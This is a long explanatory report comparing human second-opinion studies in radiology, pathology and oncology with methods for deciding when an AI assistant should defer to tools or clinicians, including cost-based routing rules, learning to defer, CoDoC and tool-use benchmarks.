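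Greenfield and colleagues make a slip of this kind in their abstract, where they write that discrepancies could have a major impact on the outcome in up to 58% of cases. The number comes from a lung cancer study in which 53 of the 91 *discrepancies* were potentially that serious. The study had 188 patients, so the share of cases was 28%, the figure Jahanzeb gives.

Experts also disagree about whether a difference between first and second opinions would change care. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, two medical oncologists separately rated the clinical impact of 93 second opinions on tissue samples and gave different ratings for 22. One tended to think about further surgery and the other about drug treatment.

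The rate of disagreement also depends on whether the second reader has seen the first report. In the CT meta-analysis, the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second radiologist had seen the first report and 12.1% when they had not. Only five studies hid the first report, so the 12.1% is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 29%), and those studies may have differed in other ways. Still, it is plausible that seeing the first report reduces disagreement, since a radiologist who has just read "no fracture" may look less hard for one. The first report may also point out something the second reader would have missed, in which case some of the reduction in disagreement is a real improvement.

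The second doctor may also have more information. At the Netherlands Cancer Institute, first and second opinions differed for 51.3% of patients who had extra imaging there and 37.2% of those who did not. The gap was similar for extra biopsies. If a new scan shows a larger tumour, the first doctor may still have read the old scan correctly.

Finally, specialists find more to change than peers do. In one study that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, full members of an abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the body CT reports they checked, compared with 2.0% for radiologists less closely attached to the division. Geijer and Geijer were surprised by how consistently subspecialists changed the original report. They suggested that hospitals might gain more from having specialists read the images in the first place than from having everything read twice, though that follows only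 if the subspecialists were right.

### Disagreement and error

Two opinions can differ without either being wrong. The two kidney estimates for the woman on rivaroxaban are both calculated correctly but lead to different doses, so the disagreement is about which estimate should set the dose.

*Second opinions for spinal surgery* found that agreement between first and second opinions on whether to operate ranged from 0% to 83% across studies. In *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, which dealt mostly with knees, spines, hips and shoulders, independent specialists confirmed only a third of the original recommendations. These rates show that surgeons have no settled view about when to operate, but we can't tell from them which surgeon gave the better advice. For some patients, both options may have been reasonable.

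A discordance rate also leaves out cases where two doctors agree and are both wrong. To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, and the Mayo study did not have an independent one. Naessens and colleagues took the final diagnosis as correct and treated any departure from it as a measure of diagnostic error. This assumption is often fair, because the later doctor has seen more of the illness, but it counts the second opinion as right in every disagreement.

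The most direct evidence on who is right comes from Andrew Rosenkrantz and colleagues, who pooled 29 studies with 12,676 second readings of scans. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Yee, 2018) reports that 32.2% of the second readings differed from the first and that 18.6% changed the patient's management. When the two readings differed, the second was the accurate one 90.5% of the time.

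The 90.5% figure may be too high. Geijer and Geijer warn that in studies of subspecialists the second reader often served as the reference standard too, which could inflate the apparent number of errors. Two studies in their review avoid this problem by looking separately at cases with a known final diagnosis. The second reading was more accurate in 84% of cases when specialists re-read scans of the brain and spine, and in 90% when paediatric radiologists re-read scans of children. So the pooled figure is probably not far off for readers of this kind. Cases with a confirmed diagnosis may still be unusual, since doctors tend to operate or take a biopsy when they already suspect something. These second readers were also specialists, often at referral centres, so there is no reason to expect an equally qualified colleague to be right in nine out of ten disagreements.

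### Second opinions measured against a reference diagnosis

Pathologists have run the most careful experiments on second opinions. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used 240 breast biopsies for which three experienced pathologists had agreed on a reference diagnosis. Each was classed as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), cancer confined to the milk ducts, or invasive cancer. Another 115 pathologists each read 60 of the cases, one slide per case, without seeing anyone else's answer.

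The researchers used these readings to simulate second opinions by combining the answers of every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same case, more than five million combinations. If the first two pathologists agreed, the researchers used their answer. If the two disagreed, the researchers used the third pathologist's answer, unless all three differed, in which case they used the middle category.

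In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise with 187 pathologists and 240 skin samples, ranging from ordinary moles to invasive melanoma. The table gives the share of diagnoses that differed from the reference. For Elmore and colleagues' study, "specialised" means reading at least ten breast biopsies a week. For Piepkorn and colleagues' study, it means having formal training or certification in skin pathology.

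| Who reads the sample | Breast biopsies | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| One pathologist | 24.7% | 47.9% |
| Second opinion on every case | 18.1% | 44.8% |
| Second opinion only when the first pathologist wanted one or policy required it | 19.2% | 45.3% |
| One pathologist, not specialised | 26.4% | 52.8% |
| One specialised pathologist | 21.5% | 40.5% |
| Specialised pathologists for every opinion | 14.3% | 36.7% |

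Both teams deliberately included many difficult cases, so these error rates are much higher than in ordinary practice. The comparisons between rows are more useful.

Getting a second opinion on every breast biopsy removed about a quarter of the errors. It helped most when a pathologist had mistaken a benign sample for something more serious, and much less with atypia. Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of atypia cases, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy for getting second opinions.

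Elmore and colleagues also tested requiring a second opinion when the first pathologist diagnoses invasive cancer, as many laboratories already do. The overall error rate fell from 24.7% to 23.9%, a change that was not statistically significant. Pathologists get invasive cancer wrong in only 3.9% of readings, so this policy sends the second reader to the cases where the first is most reliable. It may still be worthwhile, given what the treatment involves. By contrast, getting a second opinion whenever the first pathologist wanted one or policy required one achieved most of the benefit of getting one for every case. Pathologists wanted a second opinion in 35% of readings.

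The skin results are less encouraging. A second opinion on every case cut the rate of calling a lesion too severe from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the rate of calling it too mild barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.7%. This may be because most pathologists make the same mistake on some lesions, so a majority vote repeats it. The agreement figures support this explanation. Two skin pathologists gave the same diagnosis 54.8% of the time, while a single pathologist matched the reference diagnosis 52.1% of the time. Two pathologists can't both be right more often than one is, so some pairs must have agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

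Who gave the second opinion made a larger difference. When general pathologists had other general pathologists as second and third readers, their error rate fell from 52.8% to 50.1%. With up to two specialists as the later readers instead, it fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.5% for a single specialist working alone. Compared with the lone specialist, the mixed group overestimated the severity of fewer lesions (3.3% against 6.5%) but underestimated slightly more (37.4% against 34.0%), which may be the worse mistake for a possible melanoma.

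A panel's consensus is a weaker standard than the patient's outcome. Elmore and colleagues considered using the later course of the disease but rejected it because removing the tissue and treating the patient alter that course. That is a good reason, but it means the results depend on the panel's threshold for diagnosis. If the three experts in the skin study had a lower threshold for diagnosing melanoma than most pathologists do, part of the apparent under-calling is a difference in threshold. Piepkorn and colleagues themselves describe diagnosis in this area as setting a cut-off on scales that have no natural break.

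Laboratory markers give a somewhat firmer standard, since a pathologist can count stained cells. Pu, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, sent 11 breast cancer samples to 41 Chinese laboratories after three reference centres had agreed on the correct values. Agreement with those values rose from 80.9% to 90.9% when experienced pathologists gave a second opinion. The hardest sample had hormone receptors on only 1–10% of its cells. Laboratories misclassified it 82.9% of the time without a second opinion and 46.3% with one. If a laboratory reports zero for such a sample, the patient could miss a hormone treatment that might have worked.

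None of this shows that patients did better. Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, came closer by judging the likely effect of each change. Pairs of specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, reviewed 120 patients who had come there for a second opinion in 2018. They expected the second opinion to help 42 patients and harm two. For 29 of the 42, the hospital had confirmed the original diagnosis and changed only the treatment, with less surgery for 21 patients and more for six. One of the two harmed patients bled from the tumour and needed a transfusion while treatment was delayed for the second opinion.

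The two reviewers in each pair agreed almost perfectly about which treatment changes mattered, but they were judging their own hospital's advice, and colleagues can agree because they share the same habits. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say they were not trying to establish firm rates. They also estimated outcomes for a typical patient rather than following up the real ones. The study is good evidence that second opinions often lead to gentler treatment at this hospital, but weaker evidence that the gentler treatment was right.

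### How clinicians settle a difference

When two readers disagree, the method for combining their answers affects which errors remain. The simplest rule, common in screening, is to act if either reader sees something. In a study of CT scans of the colon that Geijer and Geijer include, a single reading of 186 scans found 11 cancers with five false alarms, while double reading found 12 cancers with ten false alarms.

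In consensus reading, the two radiologists talk until they agree on a report. Geijer and Geijer's review includes a direct comparison using 100 chest X-rays read for lung cancer. A single reader detected 33% of the cancers and correctly cleared 92% of the X-rays without cancer. Acting on either reader's suspicion raised detection to 46% but reduced the share correctly cleared to 87%. Consensus reading detected 37% and correctly cleared 92%. Discussion avoided the extra false alarms but lost most of the extra cancers, presumably because the reader who had spotted something sometimes gave way to the one who hadn't.

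In arbitration, a third reader examines and decides each disputed point. Geijer and Geijer distinguish this from pseudo-arbitration, in which the third reader interprets the whole image without knowing there is a dispute, and that report counts as the deciding vote. An arbitrator can go straight to the disputed shadow and spend time on it, but may be influenced by knowing that a colleague thought it mattered. Pseudo-arbitration avoids that influence but requires a complete extra reading. In a 1978 experiment with eight radiologists and 100 chest X-rays, pseudo-arbitration was the most effective method overall. It cut errors by 37% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free reading. The experiment is small and very old, but the pathology simulations, which use the same blinded third vote, also showed improvements.

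Cancer hospitals often take a disagreement to a tumour board, a regular meeting of specialists from different fields. In the programme described in *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions*, a German board discussed each patient, aligned its advice with national guidelines and recorded whether the first doctor's advice had followed them. The guidelines give the board something to check against besides its members' opinions. They can't determine what suits an unusual patient, and advice that follows them can still be wrong, but a doctor needs a reason to depart from them.

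A board may not hear both sides. At the South Carolina hospital in *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients*, specialists re-examined all the slides and images before the meeting, and the doctor who had received the referral presented the case. The first doctor's reasons would then reach the board mainly through the records. *Analysis of motives and patient satisfaction in oncological second opinions* recommends the simpler step of having the two doctors contact each other, preferably before conflicting advice unsettles the patient. A phone call can reveal, for example, that one of them had not seen the latest scan.

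Often nobody settles which opinion is right, and the patient has to choose. Benbassat (2019), in *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities*, describes this as a widely accepted right and argues that health systems should give patients tools to reconcile the opinions. The patient should have the last word when choosing between two reasonable treatments, because only the patient knows how much a longer recovery or a scar matters. But it makes no sense for the patient to decide whether cells are cancerous. A German specialist quoted in *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* said that "the patient cannot judge who is right."

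Patients may also have less choice than it seems. *Identification and synthesis of decision-making factors in vestibular schwannoma treatment* reviews how patients decide on treatment for a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. In one study, nearly all patients who saw only a physician offering focused radiation had that treatment. Those who saw a specialist ear surgeon more often chose to wait and have regular scans. Patients who received conflicting advice from different specialists reported more confusion and fatigue.

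### Pressures on the second opinion

Second doctors do not always report everything they find. Jahanzeb summarises interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided mentioning minor discrepancies to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. When they agreed with the first opinion, they also felt constrained by the risk of reducing the patient's hope. We can't tell from 26 interviews how often this happens, but a count of disagreements based on what second doctors tell patients could miss small differences that a comparison of the records might catch.

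A hospital that gives a second opinion often goes on to treat the patient, which could also push the rate up. In Heeg and colleagues' study, 62% of the previously untreated patients stayed at the institute for all of their treatment. Nobody has shown that this influenced the advice, but the possibility is another reason to prefer studies in which outsiders judge the result.

The most striking claim of distortion concerns prostate cancer, where Jahanzeb reports that urologists' recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second, even for low-risk disease. The numbers come from *Patient preferences and urologist recommendations among local-stage prostate cancer patients* (Ramsey, Zeliadt and colleagues, 2011), which also found that urologists recommended fewer treatment options at second opinions.

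However, Ramsey and colleagues compared men at a first consultation with men seeking a second opinion. These were apparently different men, so the figures are not evidence that urologists talked the same patients into surgery. Men who already lean towards an operation may be more likely to look for another surgeon. ecancer's *Do second opinions matter in prostate cancer care* describes another study, which did not find that second opinions affected treatment among low-risk men. The safest reading is that a second opinion from the same specialty is a poor check on that specialty's preferences, so a second surgeon may be the wrong person to ask about whether to operate at all.

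### Applying this to AI routing

A builder can't expect the disagreement rates in these studies to hold for an assistant and its tools. An assistant that calls a drug database only when it is unsure will often disagree with it, for the same reason that the scans the Norwegian radiologists chose needed so many changes. If the same assistant called the same database for every question, the rate would probably be much lower. A disagreement rate is therefore useful only with a description of which questions reached the tool.

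The results on blinding are easier to apply. When an assistant asks a specialist tool for a second opinion, it should pass on all the facts of the case but leave out its own conclusion. If it writes "the dose looks like 20 mg, please confirm", the suggestion might bias a medical language model's answer, though it won't affect a calculator's. About half of the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study said that they usually hide their own diagnosis when they ask for a second opinion, and software can do this every time without extra work.

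It would also help to record why two answers differ. A log entry of "disagreement" could mean that the two sides used different equations, that only one had seen a blood test, or that one misread a number. If the equations differ, someone has to decide which to follow, and a third tool's answer doesn't settle that if the tool just happens to use eGFR. If only one side had seen the blood test, the other needs to be run again with it. Only the misread number is a plain error.

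Piepkorn and colleagues found that two skin specialists plus a generalist did no better overall than one specialist alone. Similarly, if a tool is clearly better than the assistant at some kind of question, giving the assistant's answer an equal vote may add little. This favors deferring over consulting, but only where someone has already shown that the tool is better, and for most of the products doctors use, that evidence is thin or disputed.

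The clinical studies don't show how likely a given AI tool is to be right when it disagrees with the assistant. The 90% figure is for human specialists who re-read scans, often with the first report in hand, and the gains at the Dutch cancer institute came partly from new scans and biopsies that a tool would not have. The studies also don't measure how often two AI systems make the same mistake, but the skin pathologists still agreed on wrong answers after training in different places and working alone.

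## Choosing when to route a question

Second-opinion studies can't supply the error rates of an assistant and its tools, but a builder who measures those rates can use them to decide when to call a tool. In the simplest case, the tool's answer replaces the assistant's. The assistant should then route the question when

(assistant's error rate − tool's error rate) × harm of an error > cost of the call

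If the assistant answers alone, the expected harm is its error rate times the harm of an error. If the tool answers, the total is the tool's error rate times the same harm, plus the cost of the call. The assistant should use the tool when the second total is lower. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this rule for any two models used in sequence. Two papers on AI agents, *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), give essentially the same condition.

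If the assistant only consults the tool, the builder should replace the tool's error rate in the rule with the assistant's own error rate after it has seen the tool's result. That rate could be lower than the tool's if the assistant catches some of the tool's mistakes, or higher if it rejects correct results.

### What a call costs

Delay, privacy and needless alarm may matter more than the price of a call, which is easy to measure. A call to another language model might add a second or so, while a referral to a doctor can add days. Even short delays add up in a busy clinic. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians who received many prompts from an AI assistant had longer visits, though their treatment errors also fell more.

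Routing a question can expose private data even when it doesn't change the answer. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) note in *L2D-Clinical* that sending a case to a cloud-based model sends patient data to an outside company, so a hospital needs either its own copy of the model or a suitable contract. The privacy risk depends on what the assistant sends. A kidney calculator needs only age, sex, weight and creatinine, whereas a medical language model might receive the whole conversation.

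Needless alarm matters most when the assistant routes a question to a person. A user who didn't need a doctor may miss a day of work and spend it worrying. Needless alarm also burdens clinicians. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, fragment doctors' work and lead to errors.

Measuring the drawbacks of a tool call in the same units as the harm of an error takes judgement, and sensible builders will choose different numbers. It may help to divide the drawbacks by the harm, which gives the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies the call. If an error is 100 times as bad as a call, the tool has to be right at least one percentage point more often than the assistant.

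### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers yes/no questions about whether two drugs are safe to take together. It gets 8% of them wrong, and a specialist tool gets 5% wrong. If an error counts as a loss of 100 units and a call to the tool as a loss of 1, using the tool's answer avoids a loss of 3 units per question on average and adds a loss of 1, so routing is worth it.

Now suppose that 10% of the questions involve herbal remedies that the tool doesn't cover, and that it answers them anyway and gets 40% wrong. Its overall error rate becomes 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. Routing every question now adds half a unit of harm and still costs 1.

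The table gives the totals per question, assuming that the assistant is wrong 8% of the time on both kinds of question.

| Policy | Error rate | Harm from errors | Cost of calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers everything | 8% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Tool answers everything, all within its scope | 5% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Tool answers everything, 10% outside its scope | 8.5% | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
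| Tool answers only the 90% within its scope | 5.3% | 5.3 | 0.9 | 6.2 |

Routing every question to a specialist tool no longer has an advantage once about 6% of the questions are outside the tool's scope. A reliable scope check restores nearly all of the benefit, so it is probably worth building before anything more elaborate.

The averages also don't show how many answers change. If the assistant and the tool make mistakes independently, then in 1,000 in-scope questions the tool corrects 76 of the assistant's errors and introduces 46 new ones, which are commission errors. The rule gives these the same weight as the errors the tool corrects, which may be wrong. If the assistant's mistakes are mostly needless warnings, while the tool's are mostly dangerous combinations marked as safe, each new error could easily do twice as much harm as each corrected one. Routing would then do more harm than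 good, despite the tool's better score. A builder in this position should assign a separate harm value to each kind of error.

Ordinary usage logs aren't enough to estimate these numbers. *ToolGate* (2026) points out that a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, but not both. So the builder has to run a sample of questions both ways and check the answers against a reference standard.

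Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for seven models in *To Call or Not to Call*. In one task, the models described people, places and other subjects from real chat logs, with web search available. GPT-5.5, since superseded, scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32% of questions and scored 0.85. Choosing the better option for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39% of questions. GPT-5.5 therefore searched nearly often enough, but on the wrong questions. No real system could reach 0.94, because choosing in hindsight also benefits from random variation between two attempts at the same question.

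With GPT-OSS-120B, one of the open models, search improved 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling without it, but made 32% of the good answers worse.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The worked example uses average error rates, but a tool that is worse on average can still be better on particular questions. In one of Kondadadi and Ortega's tests, a small model trained to spot drug side effects in text scored 0.911 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while a general language model scored 0.765. Sending 7% of the sentences to the general model raised the score to 0.928. The test had only 500 sentences, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The general model caught more of the side effects that writers had described vaguely, which plausibly explains the gain.

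The theory of deciding case by case goes back at least to C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow studied when a classifier should reject a case instead of guessing. In the usual version of Chow's rule, every rejection has the same fixed cost, and the classifier answers only when

chance of being wrong × harm of an error ≤ cost of a rejection

If an error carries a penalty of 100 units and handing the case over carries a penalty of 5, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 95%. With the penalties fixed, that chance is the only thing it has to estimate.

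Experts are more reliable on some cases than others, and a fixed penalty for rejecting a case doesn't account for this. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer" to deal with the problem. It gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are unfair to some group of patients, the model should hand over fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues proved that their method reduces to Chow's approach when the expert's expected error is the same for every case.

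Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when deferring is free, the best policy is for the model to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. Jitkrittum and colleagues added the cost of a call, which gives the rule at the start of this section, applied to one question at a time.

Mozannar and Sontag also give a reason to train the model and the deferral rule together. Suppose a simple classifier faces two groups of patients, and the expert already handles the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both, whereas joint training can fit it to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Joint training helps a team building a narrow model from scratch, but most builders of assistants use a general model they can't retrain,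 so they can only learn when to route.

### CoDoC and later medical systems

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a medical system that chooses between a clinician and an AI that reads medical images. Google and DeepMind researchers designed it for models that cannot be retrained. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, the preprint of an article that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

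CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score, from 0 for certainly healthy to 1 for certainly diseased; the clinician's opinion; and the true diagnosis, from a biopsy or laboratory test. It doesn't need the medical images. For each possible score, it estimates how much better or worse the AI does than the clinician, using a setting for how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. It sends a case to the clinician if it estimates that the clinician does better at that score. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) illustrates a typical pattern, in which CoDoC accepts the AI's verdict at very low and very high scores and refers the cases in between to the clinician.

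The past cases may include only a few dozen cancers, so many different cut-offs can fit the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing performed almost the same as simply searching for the best cut-offs when there was plenty of data, but better on a US dataset with few cancers.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC found cancers at least as well as the standard process of two readers plus arbitration, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The researchers report a 25% cut in false positives, but the preprint's table shows specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rising from 96.1% to 96.9%, which implies a cut closer to 20%.

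The tuberculosis results are more useful for deciding whether to defer at all. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, where it chose between radiologists and each of five commercial AI systems. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of the systems but did not help the best two. It gained almost nothing with those two even when the team let it use up to ten bands of scores and train on the test data. Their scores apparently didn't usefully indicate which cases a radiologist would read better. A builder can run the same check on past cases before adopting a router.

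CoDoC also worked fairly well when moved to a different hospital. At a US site where the mammography AI had become less accurate, CoDoC beat both the AI and the clinicians after being retuned on as few as 40 local cases. But every result comes from historical records, in which the clinicians had given their opinions during ordinary work or a separate reading study. A radiologist who sees only the difficult third of cases may read them differently.

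Other researchers have taken up the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which cites CoDoC, reports that a 2025 system for grading liver scarring reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, and deferral can take advantage of such differences. CoDoC is still a standard example of assigning cases to an AI or a clinician, and the survey *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses it as one.

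Breast screening programmes have tested AI triage on current patients. In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, radiologists did not read the exams the AI classed as low risk. Their workload fell by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the approach also found more cancers. The trial is stronger evidence than CoDoC's that an AI can safely take some cases off a clinician's list, though it doesn't test CoDoC's method of learning where the clinician is better.

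A German study of 461,818 screening exams, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, gives some idea of what such triage could miss. Among the women whose radiologists used the AI, it tagged 154,891 exams as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these for further discussion anyway and found 20 cancers, which a system that trusted every "normal" tag would have missed. The AI also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists about suspicious exams. They accepted 1,077 of its warnings, which contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses.

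### Fixed lists

An assistant can't observe its own error rate on a new question, so it needs some trigger for routing. Confident errors are the hardest to catch. For example, the assistant might use eGFR instead of creatinine clearance for the woman on rivaroxaban and be sure that 20 mg is right.

The simplest trigger is a list of question types that the assistant must route, such as any dose that depends on kidney function. This would send her question to a calculator however sure the assistant was. The builder needs evidence that the tool is better for each type, and a dependable way to recognise the type. Recognising it can be hard. She asked only whether 20 mg was the right dose, for example, and never mentioned her kidneys, so the list would have to include the drug's name.

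A list misses dangerous questions that nobody thought to include. It also leads to unnecessary tool calls on easy questions and needs updating as models and tools change. Even when it triggers a call, it doesn't ensure that the tool's answer is right. If the list points to a dosing tool built around eGFR, that tool will also return 20 mg.

### The assistant's confidence

A builder can prompt an assistant to give its confidence as a percentage, or measure that confidence, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers or from how often its answer changes when the question is repeated. Routing a question whenever confidence is low requires few resources and no information about the tool.

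Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that the assistant's confidence alone puts questions in the right order for routing if the tool is equally reliable on every question. A calculator with correct inputs nearly meets this condition. A specialist tool often doesn't, because the questions the assistant is unsure about may also be outside the tool's scope. For example, an assistant that is unsure about a rare disease would send the case to a tool that doesn't cover that disease. Routing by confidence also wastes calls on questions with no settled answer, where the assistant is rightly unsure and the tool can't do better. And it can become unreliable when new questions differ from the ones used to set the threshold.

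A model's confidence is somewhat useful for deciding when to route a question, but it can be badly misleading in some cases. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model was right every time in most conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it got only four of nine trials right but still averaged 73% confidence. Nine trials is a very small sample, but a builder who set the threshold at 80% to catch these errors would also have routed many correct answers. Confidence may be even less reliable for questions about images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that all the open models tested on questions about medical images were overconfident, and that larger models were no better.

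If a builder instead tells the model to ask for help when it needs it, the result depends heavily on the model. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) revealed the details of 50 synthetic patients in four stages. At each stage, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all make the same choice. Once all the facts were revealed, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more information half the time, though there was none left. A builder who switches models may therefore change the routing policy without meaning to.

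Wu, Lee and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. The classifiers were generally better than the models' own reports at predicting when a model needed help, but they did not reliably predict whether the tool would provide it, which also depends on the tool. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models usually don't have.

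A trigger that routes questions when the assistant's confidence is low would miss the case of the woman on rivaroxaban. The assistant did the comparison correctly but with the wrong number, so nothing lowered its confidence. Lowering the threshold for routing would catch her case only by also routing a great many others.

### Predicted disagreement

Another approach is to predict whether the tool would give a different answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, developed a way to do this for a weak model that can call a stronger one. Their score is

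chance that the strong model disagrees with the weak one − chance that the strong model disagrees with itself

The subtraction matters because a strong model that keeps changing its answer isn't much help. Suppose the weak model's answer is 20 mg, and the strong model, asked many times, says 15 mg in 90% of its answers and 20 mg in 10%. The two models disagree 90% of the time. Two of the strong model's own answers disagree 18% of the time, so the score is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72 and the question is a good one to route. If the strong model were split evenly between the two doses, both disagreement rates would be 50% and the score would be zero.

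This score is a proxy for what the builder wants to know, which is the strong model's chance of being right minus the weak model's. Noorani and colleagues link the two by assuming that the strong model's spread of answers matches the true probabilities. In the first example, the strong model would then have an 82% chance of being right and the weak model a 10% chance, which again gives a difference of 0.72. This assumption is safer when the strong model is better.

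The team used repeated answers from both models to train small predictors to estimate the two chances, and nobody had to mark the answers right or wrong. Once trained, the predictors need only the question and the weak model's answer, so the system can decide whether to call the strong model without running it first.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, database queries, programming, online shopping and multi-step tool use. It beat the other methods that need no marked answers. On the first three tasks, at practical budgets, it also beat a predictor trained on whether the weak model was right. That makes sense, because knowing the weak model is wrong doesn't show whether the strong one can do better. In the tool-use test, where even the strong model struggled, subtracting its self-disagreement made no clear difference.

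Routing questions on which the assistant and the specialist tool are predicted to disagree can catch some confident errors. For example, an assistant may often compare the wrong estimate of kidney function with a dosing cut-off and give a different dose from the calculator. A predictor could learn from those disagreements to route similar questions even when the assistant is sure of its answer. It can't catch an error that the assistant and the calculator share, because it would predict little disagreement.

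The method also needs care with specialist tools, because none of these tests was medical and most used a stronger language model as the helper. A calculator with the wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time, and an X-ray model may do the same with a disease it wasn't trained on, so the subtraction removes nothing. Builders using predicted disagreement with narrow tools still need some labelled cases and a check that each question is within the tool's scope.

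### Severity of harm

The rule should account for severity through the harm an error would do. In the worked example, the tool's three-point advantage justifies a call only if an error does more than about 33 units of harm. If an error could kill someone and its harm is set at 10,000 units, an advantage of one hundredth of a percentage point is enough to break even. It therefore makes sense to route questions about blood thinners more readily than questions about hay fever.

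The main advantage of routing by severity is that an assistant may route a high-stakes question even when it is confident of the answer. This requires someone to rank possible harms in advance, and the assistant has to recognise a dangerous question. But an assistant that misjudges the answer may also misjudge the danger. If it decides that 20 mg is an ordinary dose for an ordinary patient, it may not recognise the question as high-stakes. The builder should therefore assign the severity to the drug rather than rely on the assistant's assessment of the case.

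When a tool is wrong more often than the assistant, higher stakes make routing to it worse. Severity is also a poor guide to where errors are likely, which is why requiring second opinions on invasive breast cancer reduced pathologists' overall error rate so little. And since almost any health question could be serious for someone, a loose definition of severity will send far too many people to a doctor.

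A sensible system would combine these triggers. It would rule out tools that don't cover the question, always route a short list of dangerous calculations, and use predicted disagreement or confidence for the rest, routing more readily when an error could do serious harm. It should also route a small random sample of the questions that no trigger selects, to give the builder a chance to find confident errors that the triggers missed. In the worked example, sampling 2% of questions adds at most 0.02 units per question.

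## Checking that assistants route when they should

An assistant with good tools and a sensible policy for using them can still route badly. It can fail to call a tool when it should (a missed call), call an unsuitable tool (a wrong call) or make a call that doesn't help (a needless call). These errors are fairly easy to count in tests of AI agents, because logs record every call. In consumer health products, the most important routing decision is whether to send someone to a doctor or an emergency department, and researchers disagree about how to score it.

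### Missed and wrong calls by medical agents

In *MedCTA*, Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 107 tasks involving scans, tissue slides and medical reports. Each task takes two to four tool calls, but the question never names the tools. For example, one question is what type of venous thrombosis (a clot in a vein) a CT image shows. The models have five tools for jobs such as describing an image, reading the text in it and searching for information. Clinicians checked every task and its reference sequence of calls leading to the answer.

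The best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 31.5 out of 100 when it had to choose its own tools. Three models scored 18 to 35 points higher when researchers gave them the correct next tool at each step, so that they only had to fill in the inputs and write the answer.

| Model | Chooses its own tools | Given the right tool at each step | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5 | 49.5 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 66.4 | – |
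| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 49.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9 | – | 30.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.1 | – | 47.7 |

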